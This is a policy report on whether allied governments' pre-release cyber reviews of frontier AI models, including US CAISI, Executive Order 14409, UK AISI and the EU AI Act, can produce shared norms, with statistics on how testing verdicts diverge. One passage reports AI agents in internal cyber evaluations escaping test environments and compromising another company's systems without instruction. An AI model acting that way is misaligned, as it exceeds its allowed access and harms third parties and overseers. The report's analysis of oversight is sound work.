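# Can national reviews of frontier AI models produce shared cybersecurity norms among allies?

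## What is a frontier-model review, and what would count as a shared norm?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, so a model may lose the label within months as more capable ones appear. Several allied governments now conduct pre-release reviews, in which they test such models, or have others test them, before the developer makes them generally available. In 2026, these reviews began to focus mainly on models' ability to attack and defend computer systems.

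Each government reviews frontier AI models for its own purposes and under its own rules. Whether these reviews can produce shared expectations among allies depends on what reviewers can find out and what counts as a norm.

### What a review does

The developer gives early access to testers, who may ask the model to find a flaw in software, write code that exploits the flaw, or work through a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. The results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers use to try to bring out the model's full capability. A model that fails on one attempt with no tools may succeed on its fiftieth attempt with a debugger. Testers may also probe the safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what users can do) and look for a jailbreak, a way of getting help that the developer trained the model to refuse.

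The results matter most near a threshold, the test result or capability level at which a developer or government starts to treat a model differently. OpenAI set its own threshold for "critical" cyber capability. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model meets it if it can discover unknown flaws in secure systems on its own, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. In August 2026, after running the first tests itself, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in preparation. It paused any work with Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's cyber skills before release.

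Governments are among several groups that want early access to a model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes government access from access for independent evaluators, who test models to provide assurance, and for defenders, the researchers and companies who use a model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. In practice the groups overlap, because a government may hire independent experts to do its testing and its own cyber agency is also a defender.

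A review also has limits that diplomacy cannot remove. RUSI notes that developers concede that many of their tests are harmless stand-ins for real attacks, that scores vary with chance and with scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools), and that a good score does not establish that a model would be useful in a live operation. Anthropic says that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used its own scaffolding and a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A pre-release test of the model without that scaffolding would have revealed only part of the danger.

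### Why cyber skill became the main object

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models improved from 27 percent on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. In these exercises, the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI graded its own models, and the challenges are prepared puzzles, whereas real networks have people monitoring them. Even so, a near-tripling in three months is hard to dismiss.

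By June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, expected frontier models to transform cyber attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," officials wrote in a joint statement. CNA's *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* notes that the statement gave little detail and mostly repeated standard advice, such as patching software promptly. But around the same time, the American cyber defence agency CISA, which co-signed the statement, cut the deadline for government officials to deal with serious flaws in their networks to three days, citing AI as one reason. The deadline is better evidence of alarm than the statement because officials have to act to meet it.

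The skill at issue has no purely defensive version. To repair a flaw, someone must first find it and usually show that an attacker could exploit it, which is a good part of an attack. Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that attack and defence "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques". If a developer trained the skill out of a model, defenders would lose it too. Developers and governments can instead control, up to a point, who gets the model, when, and with which safeguards.

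Software flaws also cross borders, because the same software runs in many countries. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how CERT Polska, a Polish cyber response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system of the Latvian router maker MikroTik. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they prevented attacks it had already observed. The fixes benefit router owners both in Poland and elsewhere, while someone who had found the flaws first and not reported them could have attacked routers in any country.

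OpenAI also cites a review of 27 software projects by ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's institutions. The two bodies used several frontier models, and the software's maintainers confirmed 95 percent of the 88 suspected flaws they assessed. OpenAI is a vendor describing its own product, and the percentage excludes any suspected flaws the maintainers did not assess.

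Damage from a cyberattack can also cross borders. Finnemore and Hollis (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, describe the virus that struck the oil producer Saudi Aramco in 2012. It hit about 35,000 machines, nearly three-quarters of the company's computers, and the breach changed hard drive prices around the world.

A country has a stake in its allies' reviews of frontier models. Criminals can use a model that one government clears for release to attack hospitals in another country. If the developer or the government withholds a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, defenders abroad may not have access to it.

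The testing itself gave governments another reason for concern. In 2026 AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, got out of test environments and into real systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint of October 2026, acknowledged that models in the company's internal cyber evaluations had compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face, without being instructed to target it. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders and ministers cited such incidents when they asked for mandatory testing before deployment and for common standards. A government that tests a model with strong attack skills and loosened safeguards therefore also has to contain it, and its allies have good reason to ask how it will do so.

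### Three things that "shared norms" can mean

People who call for shared norms in this field may mean quite different things. The most modest norm would be common tests. Governments would agree on the tasks, the computing budget, how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities, and how to report a score, so that a result from London means the same in Tokyo. Some groundwork exists. ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program* reports that OpenAI works with government bodies in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the EU on cyber testing, evaluation and standards, and also partners with the British government. But this work does not require the governments to agree on anything among themselves.

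Common rules would go further, with allies agreeing on the threshold at which a model gets special treatment, the conditions on which its developer may release it, and who may use it before others do. RUSI finds little agreement of this kind. Companies set their own tiers of access as they go along. The US executive order of June 2026 relies on a classified threshold, while the EU has published its legal powers to examine models. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for independent evaluators but doesn't define the phrase.

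Common restraint concerns what states do with the capabilities themselves. A government that reviews a model learns which attacks the model makes possible, and its agencies may also learn of particular flaws, which they can report to the software's makers or keep for espionage. An agreement on restraint would bind governments' own intelligence services, and governments dislike even discussing the subject. The United States, for example, has stayed silent about Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges that press reports attribute to it. Finnemore and Hollis trace this silence partly to a fear of making such attacks normal, because the United States might be especially vulnerable to them.

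Agreement on one of these does not bring agreement on the next. Police in Utah and Nevada measure drivers' blood alcohol in the same way, yet the legal limit is 0.05 percent in Utah and 0.08 in Nevada. Two allies could likewise get the same score from the same model and still disagree about releasing it, perhaps because one has a large software industry that wants the tool and the other has hospitals that run on very old systems. Common release rules would not restrain anyone's spies. They might even encourage spying, since an intelligence service gains more from a model that few others can use. Countries can also agree on restraint without sharing tests or release rules, as the United States and China did in 2015 when they agreed to forgo cyberespionage for commercial advantage.

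### What makes an expectation a norm

International relations scholars use "norm" in a fairly settled sense. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define it as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Because the standard concerns what is appropriate, people who break a norm meet disapproval, and people who keep it meet praise or, once everyone takes the norm for granted, no reaction. Common behaviour alone doesn't make a norm. If every government tests models in the month before release only because that is when developers hand them over, a government that tests a month later has done nothing wrong.

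Finnemore and Hollis break the definition of a norm into four parts: an identity (whom the norm covers), a behaviour, a basis for calling that behaviour proper, and a collective expectation. One possible norm for frontier-model reviews is that allied governments all expect one another to warn of dangerous test results before a model's release, because allies owe each other such warnings. The basis could be a law, a political agreement, a professional standard or the culture of the agencies involved.

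The members of the group need not share a motive. Finnemore and Hollis give the example of the expectation that whoever finds a software flaw should disclose it responsibly. Companies accept this to protect their profits, some researchers for the bounty, states for national security and users for their privacy. Pre-release review could rest on a similar mix, with one ally wanting to warn its banks and another wanting to learn what its own agencies could do with the model. An agreement that allows different motives is easier to reach, but it is likely to come under strain once those motives conflict, for instance when testers find a flaw that the banks need fixed and the agencies would like left unfixed.

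A norm also differs from a principle, as Martha Finnemore explains in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, a 2017 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A norm assigns conduct to someone, whereas a principle often states a goal and leaves it vague who must do what. "Advanced AI should be secure" is a principle. Governments may find principles attractive because it is hard to hold anyone to a vague duty. Announcing a rule does not make it a norm. In Finnemore's account, American complaints about commercial cyberespionage did not create a norm against it; one began to take shape only when China, the United Kingdom and other G20 countries signed on.

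Several related terms are easy to confuse with "norm". A technical standard is a specification that lets equipment work together or people measure things the same way. TCP/IP, the protocols by which computers exchange data over the internet, is voluntary, but anyone who wants to join the internet uses it. A law is binding because public authority backs it. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. Harmonisation makes national rules the same or compatible, as when members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime outlaw the same kinds of computer crime. Mutual recognition is an agreement to trust another government's work. Under such an agreement, Canada would accept a test result from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) instead of repeating the test.

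A norm can support any of these or exist without them. Responsible disclosure is a norm whether or not a statute requires it. Finnemore and Hollis give copyright law as an example of a law that sets expectations most internet users do not share.

### Three checks

This literature yields three checks for any arrangement among allies. One is whether the expectation is stated, meaning that someone has said in a treaty, a communiqué or even a letter of complaint which governments should do what. This is a little stricter than the theory, which allows norms to grow out of habit without being stated. But outsiders can rarely observe the habits of security agencies, and Finnemore and Sikkink themselves look for norms in the justifications and arguments that actors leave behind.

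Another check is whether governments follow the expectation when doing so is against their interests. An ally that shares results it had no reason to withhold provides little evidence of a norm. Sharing is better evidence when it would embarrass a national company, expose a secret method or give up a flaw that an intelligence service wants. However, Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately separate a norm's existence from compliance with it. A researcher who defines norms by obedience cannot then ask whether a norm caused the obedience. Failing this check would therefore show that a norm is weak, or that governments pay it lip service, but would not settle whether it exists. In 2016, experts were still arguing over whether China meant its pledge on commercial espionage. Insincere commitments can also gain force over time. Finnemore and Hollis observe that the Soviet Union made human-rights commitments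 insincerely in the Helsinki Accords, and that campaigners then used them against it.

The remaining check is whether others criticise a breach as breaking a rule. A government that loses access to a model will complain in any case, but "this hurts our banks" objects to harm, whereas "you agreed to warn us" appeals to a rule. The accused government's reply is also evidence. When the United States kept using land mines in South Korea, it explained at length why it had to, and Finnemore and Sikkink take that explanation as a sign that it recognised an emerging norm against land mines.

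In May 2014, more than a year before the two countries' pledge, the United States indicted five members of the Chinese military for hacking American companies. Finnemore and Hollis read the indictment as an attempt to keep such hacking from becoming accepted practice, so it was part of an effort to create a norm and cannot show that the two countries already shared one.

Criticizing a breach also requires being able to see it. When a government classifies its threshold, an ally without access to the threshold cannot tell whether a model crossed it, and so cannot know whether the government followed its own rule.

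## How do allied governments review models before release?

No allied scheme operating in November 2026 requires developers to pass a government test before releasing a model. Some schemes rely on developers' cooperation, and others on legal powers that mostly apply once a model is on sale. The American arrangements matter most to everyone else because most of the developers concerned are American. They are also the hardest to describe because two review processes run side by side and the White House has kept the rules of one secret.

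### The Commerce Department's agreements with developers

CAISI runs the older American process. It is a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had just ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). This report uses CAISI for the centre under both later names.

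CAISI has no legal right to see a model, so it gets access through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also signed, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit Trump's AI policy. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five companies as every major American frontier lab, but the list omits Meta. According to the Commerce Department, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, including some of unreleased models.

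In a review, the developer gives CAISI early access to a model, and the centre looks for what NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that a task force at the centre also lets officials from across the government test the models, including in classified settings. The developer then decides whether to improve the product.

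It was unclear in May what standards CAISI would apply. Devin Lynch, a former official in the White House cyber office, argued that the centre would have to define and publish what it was testing for, as well as whom it was testing with. NIST later took down its press release about the agreements.

A bad result has no fixed consequence, and CAISI cannot block a release. Congress has not made the centre permanent in law, so the administration can rename it, redirect it or replace its head.

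### What the June executive order provides

Trump created the other process on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Two months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* treats the order as a response to Mythos and other powerful models. Section 3 of the order, whose full text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the following steps:

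1. Federal agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber skill and set a threshold on it. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

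Under the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, which may come much earlier than its public release. Many news reports describe them instead as the last month before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 May, the government's window would open on 30 January at the earliest, and the order has no rule for the two months between the releases. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer the government a week and still meet the order's terms.

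The word "other" in "other trusted partners" implies that the American government is also a trusted partner. The order doesn't define the term or specify whether it includes foreign governments. The order names only domestic users as possible users of covered frontier models, from government bodies at every level to critical infrastructure operators, including small banks and rural hospitals.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify and must consult several other officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors, and that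 NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

Developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the benchmark as one "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests that companies could check for themselves. But under the order, the government shares assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

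The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that a French developer, for example, would have to submit an unreleased model to a foreign intelligence agency for a classified evaluation to take part in the American scheme, and its own government might well object. Allies would therefore find such a scheme awkward to join, even if Washington invited them.

Section 3 does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises.

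### Whether Washington can stop a release

Under its final clause, Section 3 cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The administration had considered going further, with an early draft that would have made the review mandatory and a later one that had a 90-day window.

The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3 and leaves their powers under other laws unchanged. That same month, the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by subjecting them to export controls, as Forlini recounts in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). They became available again after Anthropic worked with officials to strengthen security. The United States can therefore stop a release, and has done so, using powers unrelated to the review process.

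Developers who know this have a reason to cooperate with a voluntary review. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the company launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it. Both reviews took place before the agencies had finished the framework for them.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* lists other forms of leverage, including government contracts and research funding, and suggests that leading developers may have little commercial choice but to participate if the government makes participation a condition of receiving them. It isn't clear that the government has done so. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that officials could use their say over early access against companies in conflict with the administration.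 At the time, Anthropic was suing to overturn the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply chain risk.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that they had finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went over it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini describes the document at that meeting as a draft and could not establish whether it was final.

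Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for testing AI models (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Only participating companies would see the details. A group of Democratic senators had just asked for a public framework and for an explanation of which agencies would classify models as security risks, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. More than a month later, the White House still had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

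The press reported a few of the framework's contents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented jointly on a draft, and the White House reportedly accepted their request that developers remain free to run A/B tests (trials that compare two versions of a product) without government interference. The framework also reportedly covers only proprietary models. This leaves a large gap for allies, because anyone abroad can download an open-weight model on the day it is released, and no government can recall the copies. CAISI tests some open-weight models, but only after their release.

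Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment and the British government did not reply. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The secrecy matters for shared norms because allies who have not read the framework cannot know what Washington expects of developers or of allied governments.

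### The September accord and the state of CAISI

On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. The companies committed to internal evaluations of their models, independent external audits and board oversight, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Outside audits of this kind also give the public little assurance, because the developer can limit the auditor's access or end the arrangement.

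The accord also doesn't make clear what government testing is for. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role it plays if the largest companies are meant to evaluate themselves or hire someone else to do it. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may provide an answer. It has 120 days to recommend how the federal government should respond to advanced AI, so the American rules may well change again in 2027.

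CAISI is poorly placed to argue for its own role. In April 2026 the administration pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference with its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money.

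CAISI needs more money. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. IFP, an American think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it would need at least $84 million to carry out the tasks Trump's AI Action Plan assigns it. That is roughly what Britain already spends, based on the Associated Press's figures.

By November CAISI had also stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. In June, the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, but to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

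CAISI is still publishing some work. NIST's page on the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the reports of the pause. NIST also lists new CAISI guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. But allies could have downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it without American help. CAISI's findings on unreleased American models would be worth far more to them, because they cannot examine those models themselves.

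### Britain's access by consent

The British government founded UK AISI in November 2023 as a research body. Like CAISI, it tests unreleased models that developers voluntarily share. Its staff look for dangerous capabilities and ways around safeguards, report their findings to the developer, and publish selected results, usually after release. In late 2024, for example, the British and American institutes published joint reports on pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI does not set a pass mark and has no authority to delay a launch.

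Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge the institute highly effective. Its pre-release evaluations have found dozens of vulnerabilities, and it has attracted strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies. Several other national institutes, including the one in the United States, use Inspect, the institute's free testing software. An institute with good engineers and a cooperative developer may well learn more about a model than a regulator with a legal right of access but few staff to use it.

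UK AISI depends on companies' willingness to share their models because it cannot compel them to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in mid-November 2026 that changing this would still require legislation. The weakness had become obvious in September, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, during which neither UK AISI nor British ministers had any legal claim on the models.

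A statute would only partly solve the problem. Parliament could require any company that sells a model in Britain to submit it to UK AISI first. But a developer that also faced an American request to hold the model back might postpone its British launch, leaving British hospitals and banks without the model and the institute with nothing to test.

### The European Union's legal powers

The EU regulates models by law, whereas Britain relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to general-purpose models placed on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, and the European Commission supervises them through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The Commission can also designate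 a model on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

The EU's threshold is public, so a developer can work out whether its model crosses it. But it measures the scale of training, which is a poor guide to whether the model can break into a bank's systems. The American threshold is secret but based directly on cyber skill. A fairly small model with specialised training in hacking could therefore be a covered frontier model in the United States and fall below the EU's threshold, and the reverse could be true of a very large model with mediocre cyber skills.

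In the EU's scheme, the developer does most of the testing. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. It must evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must assess risks including offensive cyber capability, and report their assessment to the AI Office around the time of release.

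The Commission can then check the work. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can request the documents a developer must keep and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It may do so if the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

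Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they break their duties under the Act, give misleading information or refuse access for an evaluation. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also require the developer to reduce it. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

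None of this amounts to pre-release approval, because a developer can put a model on sale before the AI Office has tested it or even read the report on it. The Act also largely exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission's strongest powers are therefore most useful against a model that Europeans can already buy. A recall of an open-weight model would come too late, since copies would already be on thousands of private machines.

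The enforcement powers are also new. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An evaluation under Article 92 may have to wait for an information request and the developer's reply. As of mid-November 2026, it is too early to judge from practice how readily the AI Office will use its powers, or whether American companies would comply if Washington objected.

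The law's duties apply only to models on the EU market, so a developer that keeps a model out of the EU has few obligations to the AI Office. It is less clear whether the duties apply when a model is released only to a few chosen partners, as with Claude Mythos Preview. That may depend on whether any of the partners are in the EU.

### Canada, Japan, Australia, South Korea and Singapore

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count institutes similar to UK AISI in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Any of them can test an open-weight model by downloading it and a commercial model by paying for ordinary access. That access comes with the developer's safeguards switched on, which makes it hard to tell whether a model lacks a skill or is refusing to use it. To test an unreleased model, or one with looser safeguards, an institute needs the developer's agreement. OpenAI works on cyber testing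 with all of these governments except Singapore's, but it does so voluntarily and need not give them early access to every model.

South Korea has the firmest law of the five, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and submit the results to the science ministry. As in the EU, the developer does the assessment and doesn't need the ministry's approval to release the model. The country's AI safety institute, which opened in 2024 at a state electronics research centre, does research and testing but doesn't license models.

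Japan placed its AI safety institute inside a government agency for information technology in 2024, and the institute has published guides on evaluating models and testing them with attacks. A 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harmful uses and give guidance, but it carries no penalties. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, much of it for research. A Canadian bill to regulate high-impact AI systems lapsed in January 2025.

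Singapore, a close security partner of the United States but not a treaty ally, based its institute at Nanyang Technological University. Australia announced an institute only in November 2025. Neither country gave its institute the power to demand access to an unreleased model. These five governments can contribute test methods and staff to a common effort and check other people's claims about models already on sale. They depend on the developer of a new American model, or on an ally that has seen it, for early warning about it.

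### Differences of form and differences of purpose

| Scheme | Who tests, and on what basis | When | Threshold | What is public | Can the scheme stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISI agreements | CAISI and other agencies, by voluntary agreement | Before release, and afterwards for some open-weight models | None published | Few findings since June 2026, among them one on a Chinese model | No |
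| US: Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, by voluntary framework; the NSA director decides which models qualify | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Classified test of cyber skill | The order, but not the framework or benchmark | No, though the government has used export controls |
| UK: AISI | AISI, by developers' consent | Before release if the developer agrees | None with legal effect | Selected findings | No |
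| EU: AI Act | The developer by legal duty; the AI Office or its experts can check | Mainly once the model is on the EU market | Training computation, or designation by the Commission | The law, the threshold and the code of practice | Not in advance; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later |
| South Korea | The developer by legal duty; the national institute by agreement | Throughout the model's life | Training computation | The law and the threshold | No approval needed before release |
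| Canada, Japan, Australia, Singapore | National institutes, by ordinary access or developers' consent | Usually after release | None with legal effect | Guides and research | No |

Several of these differences are matters of form. Testers can learn the same things about a model whether the developer shares it under a contract or a statute. Governments could also align their timing. If the United States has a model for 30 days, nothing technical prevents Britain or the AI Office from testing it during the same period. Even voluntary and compulsory schemes are more alike than they sound. American officials have halted a release under a supposedly voluntary system, and the EU's binding law lets developers release a model first and answer questions later.

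The reviews differ even more in purpose. The American order's stated aim is to harden American systems and promote American industry, and an intelligence agency decides which models deserve attention. UK AISI tries to understand what models can do and help developers fix weaknesses. The AI Office enforces a law that protects people in the EU from many kinds of systemic risk, including cyberattacks.

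If all three found that a new model could break into hospital networks, American officials would have to decide which trusted partners should get the model early to repair their defences. UK AISI would report the problem to the developer and warn the rest of the British government. The AI Office would ask whether the developer had met its legal duties and what it must change to stay on the market. Each could accept the others' test results, but their decisions would not help it make its own.

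The governments' purposes also conflict directly. CAISI's published tasks include representing American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. CAISI is the obvious American partner for an ally that wants common tests, but its job is also to oppose any common legal threshold that ally proposes if Washington considers it burdensome.

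## Would two governments testing the same model reach the same verdict?

Even if two allies set aside their differences of purpose and ask only whether a new model can break into a company's network, they could reach opposite answers by chance or because they tested the model differently. Testers can fairly easily reduce the effect of chance by running more tests. Differences in method are harder to remove, and more testing makes them easier to see.

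### How runs become a verdict

In a test on a cyber range, testers put the model on one machine in the network and give it a goal and tools such as a command line. The model then works alone, often for hours, until it reaches the goal, gives up or uses up its budget. Testers usually set the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Because models choose their words partly at random, one run may go quite differently from the next, so testers repeat the exercise and count the successes. Someone then has to decide how many successes, on how hard a range, make a model dangerous.

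UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from scouting to full takeover. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. At the end of that month, UK AISI added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished in 2 of 10 runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

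Governments could look at the same ten runs of Mythos Preview and reach different verdicts. One that worries about a single successful attack would call the model dangerous because it finished the range at least once, while one that looks for reliable success, say in half the runs, would not. A government that counts steps would have to decide whether 22 out of 32 is a lot.

Ten runs are also too few to tell the two models apart. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is about 7 to 65 percent, so GPT-5.5 may well be the better attacker.

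There is a similar problem with UK AISI's shorter capture-the-flag tests. The institute's April report on Mythos Preview gave the model a 73 percent success rate on expert-level tasks. Its 30 April report, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today, gave Mythos Preview 68.6 percent on the hardest tasks and GPT-5.5 71.4 percent. Mythos Preview is therefore ahead if its 73 percent from the first report is compared with GPT-5.5's score, but behind if both scores come from the second. The differences are small, and the tasks, the number of attempts or the version of the model may have changed between reports. But both reports came from one institute in one month, and two institutes in different countries would have many more reasons to get different results.

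### An illustration of luck and method

In an example with made-up figures, two agencies both classify a model as dangerous if it completes a range in at least half the runs. The model's true success rate, which neither agency knows, is 40 percent, so it isn't dangerous under their rule.

With ten runs, an agency has a 37 percent chance of seeing five or more successes and wrongly calling the model dangerous. The agencies disagree when only one of them makes this mistake, which happens about 46 percent of the time (2 × 0.37 × 0.63), nearly as often as if each had tossed a coin. With 40 runs each, the chance of a mistake falls to 13 percent and the chance of disagreement to about 23 percent.

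Suppose the second agency has better engineers, whose prompts and tools raise the model's success rate to 60 percent. With ten runs, the second agency calls the model dangerous 83 percent of the time and the first still does 37 percent of the time, so they disagree in about 59 percent of cases. With 40 runs, those figures become 93 and 13 percent, and the agencies disagree in about 82 percent of cases.

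| Runs by each agency | Chance of disagreement with the same method (success rates of 40% and 40%) | Chance of disagreement with different elicitation (40% and 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 59% |
| 40 | 23% | 82% |
| 100 | 5% | 96% |

With more runs, each agency's measured success rate gets closer to the rate its own method produces. If the methods match, both results approach 40 percent and the agencies agree. If the methods differ, one result approaches 40 percent and the other 60 percent, on either side of the cutoff, and the agencies become almost certain to disagree. A minister who saw the two verdicts might suspect politics or carelessness, even though both agencies had counted correctly.

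The second agency's result is probably the better measure of what the model can do. Its engineers got the model to show an ability that the first agency missed, and an attacker may have good engineers too. Allies could therefore agree to accept the higher score once they had ruled out cheating by the model and faults in the range. But the first agency can rule these out only if it learns how the second one ran its test.

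Luck matters much less when the success rate is far from the cutoff. If a model succeeds 90 percent of the time, ten runs will almost always put it on the right side of the cutoff. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running a test while the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise enough. Two agencies using it might run a test a different number of times and still get equally precise estimates.

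### What the joint tests found

Governments have tried testing models together, mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines the network's three published joint exercises: a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024, and larger exercises in February and July 2025.

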